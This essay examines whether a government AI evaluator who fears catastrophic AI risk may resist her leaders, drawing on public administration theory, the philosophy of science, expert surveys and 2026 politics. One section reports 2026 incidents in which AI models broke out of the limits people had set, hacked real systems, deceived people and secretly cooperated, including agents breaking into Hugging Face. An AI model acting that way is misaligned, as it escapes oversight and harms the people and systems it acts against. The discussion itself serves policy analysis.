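Some scholars think officials owe loyalty to a purpose, such as public health or public safety, as well as to their current leaders. An AI evaluator who held this ideal, called mission commitment, would write the memo against her leaders' policy, as a neutral official would. But if they ignored her and she thought the danger was grave, she would keep pressing and might eventually take her warning outside the government.

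The strongest case for an official committed to reducing AI risk is that she is doing what the public pays her for when she makes choices with safety in mind. Officials can't avoid making choices that affect who gets hurt, and governments set up safety agencies to protect people. She may also work harder because she cares. If her leaders lose interest in the danger, she may be one of the few people in a position to notice it growing.

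### Public values in the open

In 1968 a group of scholars met at Minnowbrook, a conference centre affiliated with Syracuse University, because they thought public administration lacked an ethic of social justice. PA Times, a public administration magazine, traces the New Public Administration to this meeting. The movement held that officials are never free of values and should follow explicit moral norms.

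George Frederickson became its best-known theorist. Earlier scholars had asked how to provide better services with the same money, or the same services for less. In 1971 Frederickson added another question: "Does this service enhance social equity?" (quoted in Riccucci 2018, *On Our Journey to Achieving Social Equity*). He wanted officials to increase the political power and economic well-being of disadvantaged minorities, because he thought representative democracy was reversing discrimination very slowly or not at all.

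Frederickson (2005) argued in *The State of Social Equity in American Public Administration* that officials have to interpret the laws they carry out, because laws are rarely precise enough to apply identically in every case, and that these interpretations help some people more than others. He concluded that neutral implementation is "not strictly possible" and that administrators can't leave it to lawmakers to address injustice. He urged them to join the "war of ideas" and to ask whom each programme is good for.

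An evaluator could ask this about the threshold at which a model fails her test. A stricter threshold helps protect people whom an attacker might poison, but makes it harder for the company to release the model. She has to choose a threshold, and Frederickson's argument suggests that she should consider both groups when she does.

Defenders of neutral competence would reply that she should let her leaders choose the threshold. Frederickson's cause also had unusually strong support in law, since Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act before the scholars met at Minnowbrook. An official who wants governments to slow AI down can cite much less law.

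### Zealots, advocates and statesmen

Officials can be committed to very different things. The economist Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, described two purely selfish types: climbers, who want power, income and prestige, and conservers, who want security and convenience. His other three types combine self-interest with loyalty to something larger:

- Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy or idea. Downs's example was Billy Mitchell, the American general who campaigned for military aircraft.
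- Advocates are loyal to a broader set of policies or to an organisation. They judge fairly between proposals inside it, but take its side against outsiders.
- Statesmen are loyal to the nation or society as a whole.

Downs sorted officials by the breadth of their loyalties, so an evaluator who fears that AI could kill everyone might be a zealot, an advocate or a statesman. She is a zealot if she wants to halt new models whatever her tests find, and an advocate if she mostly defends her institute's budget and methods against other departments. A statesman would weigh the danger against the medicines that AI might help to discover, and might still conclude that governments should slow AI development. The zealot will probably think of herself as a statesman because she is trying to save everybody, but her loyalty is to a single policy.

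Governments benefit somewhat from zealots. Downs thought new agencies sometimes begin when zealots outside government develop an idea, and that agencies later come to care more about preserving themselves than about doing their job well. A few committed people might slow that decline. Mitchell was also largely right about air power, although the army court-martialled him for insubordination in 1925.

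Downs also expected officials to distort the information they pass to their superiors, partly to favour the policies they hold sacred. That makes a zealot more worrying as a tester than as an adviser, because her leaders can allow for her passion when she argues in a meeting, but this is harder with a test result if they don't know how her passion affected it.

### The engineer's duty to warn

Carl Friedrich's idea that officials answer to their profession has a more demanding form in engineering and medicine. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. An engineer whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Doctors have similar duties to speak up when they think patients are at risk. These duties exist because the public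 can't check the work and has to trust those who can.

In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised against launching in cold weather because rubber seals might fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next day, and all seven crew members died.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model guided six out of ten novices through making a toxin, and her director tells her to leave this out of the report. Much like the Thiokol engineers, she has a specific finding about a specific product, she understands it better than the people deciding, and lives may depend on it. It is reasonable to expect her to object and, if that fails, to tell someone with authority over the director.

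Her belief that AI could kill everyone is harder to fit into this duty. The Thiokol engineers could point to damaged seals from earlier flights, but her forecast depends on models that nobody has built yet. Model evaluators also have no equivalent of a medical regulator. Anyone can use the title, and no licensing body sets standards for competent tests or strikes off evaluators who invent results.

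The professional duty requires the engineer to give a warning, but it doesn't let the engineer decide whether to launch. An evaluator who followed it would not be entitled to stall her leaders' instructions, and she would have a good reason not to publish details that could help someone make the toxin.

### Guerrilla government

Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, first faced the problem at 28, when she ran policy and planning for a state environmental agency. One of her most creative employees was leaking data, working secretly with environmental groups and attacking the governor's water policies at public hearings. Her boss shouted at her to fire the employee.

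O'Leary later called this kind of behaviour "guerrilla government", meaning the actions of public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, usually without going public. Her examples include scientists in the Seattle office of the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan, who planned a joint strategy without their political appointees' knowledge and didn't carry out orders they disagreed with. Guerrillas may also ghost-write letters for interest groups or leave a superior's mistakes uncorrected. One of their most common methods is delay, as when an evaluator quietly takes three extra weeks to carry out an instruction.

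The "Nevada Four" make guerrillas look better. Three scientists at the US Interior Department and one at Nevada's wildlife department campaigned covertly to get water for the state's wetlands. They helped get a bill through Congress even though their superiors had testified against it, and Nevada's voters backed the cause in a referendum. The four deceived their bosses, but elected representatives and voters still made the final decisions. If an evaluator secretly weakened a policy by delaying it, neither representatives nor voters would get to decide on the change.

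O'Leary found that guerrilla activity tends to grow under four conditions:

- officials have few chances to object internally;
- objecting openly seems to cost more than acting in secret;
- the issue touches deeply held values;
- officials believe that quitting would make things worse.

An evaluator who thinks AI could kill everyone, and that her replacement would care less, already meets the last two conditions. Her leaders can still affect the first two. O'Leary warned in *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (University of Kansas, 2017) that the more leaders suppress professionals, "the more likely people are to say 'watch me.'" *Leading with dissent* (Cox, 2025) likewise suggests that leaders may reduce the risk by encouraging dissent and listening to it.

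O'Leary's research explains how guerrillas think and work, but it can't show how common they are. She relied on interviews, observation, stories and published sources, and officials who never get caught are unlikely to appear in published sources. Her subjects include officials who saved lives and others who held up permits out of spite, and she doesn't treat them as heroes.

### Could the British civil service guard the constitution?

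In Britain, the debate about mission often concerns loyalty to the constitution. Yong's *Bureaucracy and Distrust* begins with a story from 2019, when Boris Johnson was prime minister. Parliament had passed a law that could force him to ask the European Union to delay Brexit. Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings mused about ignoring it and barricading themselves in Downing Street until the police dragged them out. Helen MacNamara, a senior official, told them, "We all work for the Queen," and said the civil service wouldn't protect them. Johnson then sent the EU a letter asking for the delay.

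Yong points out that officials also helped Johnson a great deal that year, even if the previous example sounds like the work of a guardian. When the Palace worried about his plan to suspend Parliament for several weeks, senior officials assured it that everything was proper. The Supreme Court later ruled the suspension unlawful.

Yong concludes that the British civil service is a weak guardian. Officials answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament, so officials have no independent source of authority. Some have claimed that officials owe a higher duty to the Crown, but nobody can say clearly what the Crown's interests are when they differ from the government's. Armstrong rejected the idea of a higher duty in his 1985 memorandum, written after a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, an official who had leaked government information because he believed it was in the public interest. In 2024 a High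 Court judge was wary of the same idea when a civil service union raised it in a case about sending asylum seekers to Rwanda.

Yong considers how the civil service would respond to an imaginary populist government called "Transform", which lawfully restructures departments, makes mass redundancies and brings in large numbers of political advisers. He predicts that officials would try to be responsive and would eventually capitulate. They could refuse an instruction that was clearly illegal under domestic law. A lawful instruction that would do great damage is a harder case, and he thinks it is also more likely.

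A minister who told UK AISI to stop testing whether models can escape human control would probably be giving a lawful instruction of this kind. An evaluator could argue against it, but she couldn't claim constitutional authority to block it.

Yong is mostly describing how things are, but he would like the service's other values to have firmer support. He discusses an Institute for Government proposal for a statutory duty to maintain the service's ability to do its job in future. That duty might give an evaluator grounds to object if ministers dismantled her team, because a later government might need it, but not if they adopted a policy of building AI faster.

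### Does conviction improve work?

Researchers call the wish to help the public through one's work "public service motivation". Economists have argued that organisations with a clear mission attract people who share it, and that these people need less financial reward to work hard. Supporters can also offer anecdotes. Dan Honig's book *Mission Driven Bureaucrats*, which Yong cites, describes how hundreds of thousands of US officials kept coming to work without pay during the government shutdown that began in 2018. But many had no choice, because agencies order essential staff to work through shutdowns.

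Better evidence comes from officials who buy goods and services for the US government. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then linked more than 15,000 procurement officers to 1,079,923 contracts. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of her own party with her contracts under other presidents. This removes the effect of some officers being better at the job than others.

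The average contract cost 18.6 per cent more than its initial price. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1 per cent of the initial price, or about $10,000 on a $1 million contract. That made the overrun about 6 per cent larger than average.

| Contracts | Average overrun (% of initial price) | Reduction when officer and president share a party (percentage points) |
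|---|---|---|
| All | 18.6 | 1.1 |
| Under $25,000 | 11.6 | 0.4 (not statistically significant) |
| $25,000 and over | 28.2 | 1.8 |

The effect was concentrated in larger contracts, perhaps because they tend to be more complex and to depend more on the officer's effort. It was about the same size for Democrats and Republicans. Matched officers didn't get fewer or easier contracts than mismatched officers, and good results didn't improve their chances of promotion any more.

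Spenkuch and colleagues suspected that morale was the cause. They checked this using about 5.6 million responses to a government staff survey from 2006 to 2020, which asked about effort and the organisation's mission. The survey was anonymous and didn't ask about party, so they estimated each person's chance of being a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. Under Democratic presidents, people in more heavily Democratic groups said they were more willing to put in extra effort and identified more with their organisation's mission. This is direct evidence on mission match and effort, but it is only suggestive because it relies on self-reports and estimates of party affiliation.

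These findings are weak evidence about how an AI testing body would perform. The contract data record whether an official shares the president's party, and a Democrat and a Republican may be equally afraid of AI. Procurement also has a clear measure of success, whereas nobody can check an evaluator's report against a model's true level of danger. Nor does more effort guarantee more accuracy. A frightened evaluator might run twice as many tests as an indifferent colleague but stop checking for errors once she found the danger she expected.

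The study also gives supporters of mission commitment reason to worry, because the same officers did worse work when the presidency changed hands. If evaluators react the same way, someone who excels under leaders who share her fear may do poorly under leaders who don't. A supporter of responsiveness could take this as a reason to let each president choose more of the staff, but if the gain is about 1 per cent, the loss from replacing experienced testers after every election could easily be larger.

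A testing body could get more relevant evidence with little effort. It could ask its evaluators how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, have those who are worried and those who aren't test the same model separately, and check whose results other laboratories can reproduce.

### The colleague who fears safety rules

Anyone defending mission commitment must also consider the colleague who sincerely thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. If conviction entitles the evaluator to resist her leaders, it also entitles him to resist his when a president who favours strict regulation takes office.

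He might even have the better claim to be serving the US centre's current mission, which includes opposing burdensome regulation abroad. She could reply that the centre began as the AI Safety Institute. But then each is loyal to the version of the mission they prefer, and leaders of both parties can say they were entitled to change it.

People who admire committed officials usually picture ones they agree with. Kling's *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations* applies Downs's term "zealot" to Elon Musk and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., neither of whom was a career official. O'Leary mentions police officers who defy their departments because they believe they are fighting crime. Many people who would cheer a scientist for leaking a climate report would be horrified by those officers.

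A defender could answer that some missions are better than others, and that preventing extinction matters more than speeding up medicine. That may well be true, but the colleague would reject this ranking because he doubts that AI will cause extinction at all. A rule for officials has to work when they disagree about the facts. Tying each official's mission to her agency's legal purpose would rule out purely private causes, but it would still leave much to argue about wherever the law is vague or doesn't mention AI.

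### Openness, legality and consequences

Defenders of mission commitment therefore tend to limit how officials may act on their convictions. O'Leary suggests that would-be guerrillas ask themselves whether the harm is immediate, permanent and irreversible, whether they are obeying the law, and whether they have tried every reasonable alternative. She also suggests they ask whether it would be more ethical to act openly and to approach sympathetic legislators before the media, and finally whether they are correct.

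The demand for openness best addresses the problem of the colleague. If he has to put his objections to safety rules in writing under his own name, his leaders and the evaluator can reply to them. It also rules out the evaluator's secret delay, however frightened she is, because her leaders can't correct a mistake they don't know she has made.

She could not legally release a withheld test result unless a whistleblower law or some other rule allowed it. Some scholars accept resistance beyond ordinary legal channels, but only in extreme cases. Yong cites a list of such cases by Barry Bozeman and colleagues, which includes extraordinary efforts to restrict voting rights and elected officials inciting political violence. A decision to build AI faster is nothing like these, even if it turns out to be a terrible mistake.

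A committed official who accepts these limits will behave much like a neutral one on most days. But if their leaders have heard a serious warning and rejected it, the neutral official would carry out the policy or leave quietly, while the committed one might resign and explain why, or take the warning to someone else through a lawful route.

Resignation is the clearest way to accept the consequences. Elizabeth Wilmshurst left the Foreign Office in 2003 over the legality of invading Iraq. Sir Jonathan Jones, the head of the government's legal service, resigned in 2020 over plans to break international law. Both gave up their jobs rather than obstruct the government in secret. But resignations can also harm the mission. Christian Schuster and colleagues, whom Yong quotes, warned in 2022 that bad leaders gain more freedom to act when principled officials leave. If everyone at a testing body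 who feared AI resigned, the body might stop looking for the dangers they feared.

Edward Snowden's case shows how hard it can be to demand that officials accept punishment. Snowden, a contractor, leaked a huge number of secret files about American surveillance in 2013. He identified himself publicly, but he has lived in Russia, out of reach of American prosecutors. He had studied the case of Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official who took concerns about surveillance to Congress and a newspaper. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act. Their main case collapsed, but he lost his job and his savings. An official who expects open dissent to ruin her has a strong reason to dissent in secret, and then nobody can correct her if she is wrong.

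## Is concern about catastrophic AI risk a technical judgment or a political commitment?

A neutral official reports what she finds and keeps her politics to herself. An evaluator who fears that AI could kill everyone may not know whether that fear is a finding or politics. It probably has four parts:

- a forecast, for example that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing most people this century;
- a view of how much risk is acceptable, for example that 5 per cent is far too much to accept for the benefits of AI;
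- a preferred policy, such as making companies slow down;
- membership of a movement, in her case the AI safety community.

People can hold some of these without the others. One colleague may accept her 5 per cent forecast and think the risk worth taking for new medicines. Another may find the risk appalling but oppose a slowdown because he expects China to carry on. The Trump administration made that last argument in September 2026, when Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted its answer to worried AI researchers: "We can't pause." This objection to her policy could be correct even if her forecast is too.

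### Can a forecast be free of values?

According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study and what society does with the answers, but they should not influence whether a scientist accepts a hypothesis. If scientists can meet this ideal, the evaluator can forecast as a scientist and leave everything else to her leaders.

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientific work itself requires value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner thought this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. An evaluator who reports that an AI model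 can't help a novice make a toxin is in much the same position as someone testing the drug.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 5 per cent is the right figure, and the evidence for that is incomplete too. Isaac Levi offered a different defence in 1960, arguing that scientists commit themselves to shared standards of proof, which they apply whatever the practical stakes.

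Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). "Inductive risk" is the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim, and Douglas pointed out that scientists take this risk long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours, and someone had to decide how to count the doubtful slides. Counting them as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and makes missing a real danger less likely.

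AI evaluators also have to decide how to count ambiguous results, such as when a novice gets nine steps of a ten-step recipe right, or a model refuses at first and then helps after the fifth request. Jeffrey's advice to report a probability doesn't remove these choices, because evaluators have to make them before they can calculate a probability.

In a 2009 book, Douglas argued that scientists may use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. By this standard, the evaluator may run extra tests before she clears a model because a missed danger could be deadly, but her wish for a slowdown doesn't justify calling the model dangerous.

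Gregor Betz, who defended the value-free ideal in 2013, thought scientists could avoid even the permitted kind of influence from values by hedging. The evaluator could write that between four and eight novices out of ten succeeded, depending on how one counts partial success. Hedging works well for a single test but less well for the chance of human extinction, where an honest range might run from under 1 per cent to 50 per cent and a minister would learn little from it.

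### Two officials who agree on 5 per cent

The role of values is easier to see once an official has a forecast and must decide whether to warn. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, such as delayed medicines and lost growth, and M the harm from a missed disaster. Assume for now that a warning always prevents the disaster and does no harm if the danger is real. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected harm from silence is p × M and the expected harm from warning is (1 − p) × F. Warning is right when silence has the greater expected harm, which happens when p is greater than F/(F + M).

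| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a missed disaster | 9F | 99F |
| Expected cost of silence | 0.45F | 4.95F |
| Expected cost of warning | 0.95F | 0.95F |
| Threshold for warning | 10% | 1% |
| Advice | Stay silent | Warn |

The two officials agree on the science. The second may simply count the loss of all future generations, while the first counts only people alive today, and testing a model cannot settle who is right. But a minister who hears one official warn and the other decline to will probably assume, wrongly, that they read the evidence differently.

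The disagreement over costs is partly factual, since economists can estimate how a delay would affect growth. Whether anyone would listen is also partly a factual question. If a warning has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, M in the formula shrinks to a tenth and the second official's threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. She should then stay silent too. Someone who says that a pause is pointless because China won't join it is making this kind of argument.

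The threshold for giving a warning also depends on its form. A private memo that turns out to be wrong wastes a few hours of a minister's time, whereas a public alarm could move markets. If a mistaken memo does a hundredth as much harm as a mistaken public alarm and a memo is just as likely to work, the first official's threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Both officials should then write the memo, though only one should go public.

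Real officials differ in this way. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners, 87 per cent of them current or former government employees. They asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 and, separately, how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. On the second question, 35 per cent chose a limit below 1 per cent, 12 per cent chose 20 per cent or higher, and 24 per cent were too unsure to name one.

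Only 56 people gave definite answers to both survey questions. Of these, 61 per cent put the risk at or above the limit they would accept. That figure includes 16 per cent whose two answers fell in the same range, so only 45 per cent clearly put the risk above their limit. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so people who already cared about AI policy were probably more likely to take part.

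### What AI researchers forecast

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the best-known survey in 2023. It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals, a response rate of about 15 per cent. One version of a question, answered by 1,321 of them, asked how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

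Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the wording of the question about extinction. "Disempowerment" also covers futures in which nobody dies, so the 5 per cent isn't a forecast that AI will kill everyone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method. The group did not reveal the topic in its invitations, paid participants and tested the questions on people who explained their thinking aloud as they answered. Hiding the topic was a sensible precaution, because people who fear AI might otherwise have been more likely to reply.

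In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 of the responses; the response rate was 7.6 per cent. The researchers were asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than for a probability. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent. Nine per cent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

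The two surveys seem to conflict because they measure different things. A researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues show that catastrophe isn't what most AI researchers think about first, but not that most researchers consider it negligible.

More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about AI killing more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

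| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute defined "rapid" progress as AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. An official with a 1 per cent threshold would warn about this century's risk in either case. If the threshold were 10 per cent, the median forecast would reach but not exceed it, even with rapid progress.

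Some individuals give much higher numbers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collected some responses from his peers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. Paul Christiano, whose appointment to the US centre had caused a dispute in 2024, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s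 human extinction warning*.

These people know the technology unusually well, but because they chose to speak, their views are weak evidence of what the typical researcher thinks. Self-selection can change survey answers greatly. Researchers put a slightly reworded version of the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, and the median answer before the talks began was between 40 and 60 per cent. An evaluator who says 5 per cent is close to the middle of her profession as of 2023. If she says 50 per cent she isn't a crank, but she should tell her leaders that most surveyed experts would give a much lower figure.

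### What the models have done

The evaluator's forecast should also depend on what AI systems do, not only on surveys of opinion. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, found wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. It judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause it, though they were improving in relevant ways.

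Events soon cast some doubt on that judgment. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI published accounts of incidents involving advanced models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several cases in which models broke out of the limits people had set and acted against real computer systems. They say these cases showed AI hacking from start to finish without human help, deceiving people, and secretly cooperating to solve hard tasks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its work on frontier models.

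For a catastrophe to happen, models must be able to escape their limits, they must do so, and people must then fail to stop them. The incidents are strong evidence for the first two conditions, at least on a small scale, but much weaker evidence for the third, since people discovered what had happened and OpenAI was able to respond. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent in 2024 has good reason to raise that figure now, but she can't tell from the incidents whether to raise it to 4 or 40.

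### How political the issue has become

A technical question can still divide the parties, as climate change did. Fear of AI hasn't yet divided American voters nearly as sharply, although there are signs that it is starting to.

In a September Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI eventually destroying humanity (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that month found that 64 per cent, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider split when it asked whether the risks of AI were "very serious".

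| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 | The Express Tribune |
| Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% | 14 | The Express Tribune |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |

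In the Politico poll, voters disagreed less about the danger of AI than about what to do about it, and concern about China widened that disagreement. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that respondents split on whether a slowdown was acceptable if America might fall behind China, and that Trump voters were especially keen to keep America's lead.

The trend is more worrying for an official who wants to look impartial. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. The latest figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are 61 and 44 per cent. An official who expresses this concern now sounds slightly more like a liberal, which was not the case in 2023, even though conservatives have hardly changed their minds.

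Both parties are also divided internally. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have let AI companies submit new models for voluntary government testing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against it. That same week more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to go further and require approval before models are released. In a poll of Republican voters, 79 per cent favoured government safety tests, though the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns on AI risk. Democrats are split too, since 42 per cent of Harris voters did not back a pause and both of the big super PAC networks that spent on AI in the midterms have Democratic arms.

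Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

In the spring of 2026, officials in Washington were mostly arguing about testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* covered new agreements that let the US centre examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June the government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. By the autumn, after Coxon's resignation and calls for restraint from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, politicians were arguing about whether to slow AI down at all. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in October, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that loss of control had become a more pressing concern and that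 Trump opposed a slowdown because of China.

This makes it riskier than it used to be for an official to say that governments should slow AI down. That opinion was unusual when few politicians had a position on it, but it now contradicts the president's position.

### Is one movement behind the concern?

Some critics think the whole debate is a campaign by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement is an important source of money and staff for AI safety. If the critics are right, a government that hires an evaluator worried about catastrophic AI risk is employing a campaigner.

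*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, bases its case on people, money and timing. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed their incident on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills. Both had received donations linked to Anthropic. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI, helped organise. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a philanthropic group that received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) similarly reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that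 warn about AI.

These links show that people who know each other and share donors helped to organise a campaign, which matters because a voter who thought the groups were unconnected would have been misled. Other parts of Wang's case are weaker. AI agents had broken into a company, which was a good enough reason for members of Congress to introduce AI bills that week. Wang also counts it against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, that he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute exists to promote technological progress, so working there is weak evidence that he wants less of it.

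The letter was also milder than the call for the government to slow automated AI development that Wang describes. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked for help building the tools to slow down if that ever became necessary.

Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk don't obviously belong to the effective altruism movement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. They also include Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who used to run an institute close to effective altruism. Grants from effective altruists would not easily explain the letter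 that Bannon signed, or the fears of 60 per cent of Trump voters.

Another common suspicion is that the warnings are marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon denied this, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him saying that executives tone down their fears for the press. About half of the Politico poll's respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent suspected marketing. Sincerity doesn't rule out coordination, because people who fear a disaster have good reason to organise.

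The critics have a point about some of the research. Wang reports that the Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its funding from a foundation set up by the effective altruist Dustin Moskovitz. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey of national-security practitioners, and two of its four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Impacts has a long-standing interest in existential risk, as O'Donovan and colleagues complain. So most surveys that ask experts for a probability of catastrophe come from organisations that take the possibility seriously, while the large survey by sceptics didn't ask for one.

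That is a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A median of 2 per cent by 2100 if progress is slow isn't what a campaigner would choose to publish. It would help if worried and sceptical researchers ran a joint survey, agreeing on the sample and the wording before anyone sees an answer.

### Which parts belong to the expert

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how people use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out the available policies and what each would involve, so that others can choose. Pielke considered all four legitimate but objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert promotes a policy while claiming only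 to report the science.

Pielke also thought the right role depends on the kind of dispute. If a tornado is coming, everyone in the room wants to survive, so a good forecast more or less settles what to do. No amount of information would settle a dispute about abortion. AI risk resembles both cases, because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction but people disagree about the probability, how much risk to accept and what a slowdown would achieve.

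The evaluator's forecast is a technical judgment, though a shaky one, and she can give it as a science arbiter. Her leaders are entitled to ask for her reasons and which test results would change her mind. If she can't think of any, they should suspect that she holds the forecast for some reason other than the evidence. A minister should want a scientist to be willing to revise her estimate, though that willingness might weaken her claim in a British tribunal that her belief is protected.

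Her view of acceptable risk is mostly a value judgment, and a government body shouldn't let its testers settle it by choosing thresholds that nobody else sees. She can act as an honest broker instead. For example, she might tell a minister that with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, he should act if he thinks a missed disaster is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and leave that judgment to him.

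If an official who tests AI models wants governments to slow AI down, that is a political commitment, even if it follows sensibly from her forecast and her values. It also depends on guesses about China, the economy and voters, and she has no special authority on those subjects. Outside work she may advocate it as far as the law allows, though that leaves open whether advocacy reduces public trust in scientists. At work she should label it as a recommendation and present her forecast separately, so that a minister who rejects the policy can still use the forecast.

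Her membership of the AI safety community is separate from her technical judgments and the policies she supports. The community may have taught her most of what she knows about testing, and it may also have surrounded her with people who all give high estimates of the risk. Her leaders can't tell how it has affected her work from a list of her friends and former employers. They would learn more by comparing her results with an outsider's. If money from the movement has paid for her training or salary, they also have to consider whether she has a conflict of interest.

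## Disputes over safety-community hires at the US AI testing centre

Two appointments at the US centre led to public disputes. In 2024 some staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano because of his links to effective altruism. In 2026 the Trump administration dropped Collin Burns as the centre's director within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. Neither man had yet produced a test result there, so the objectors could only predict how he would behave.

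### The reported revolt against Paul Christiano

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at the centre's parent agency, NIST, had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

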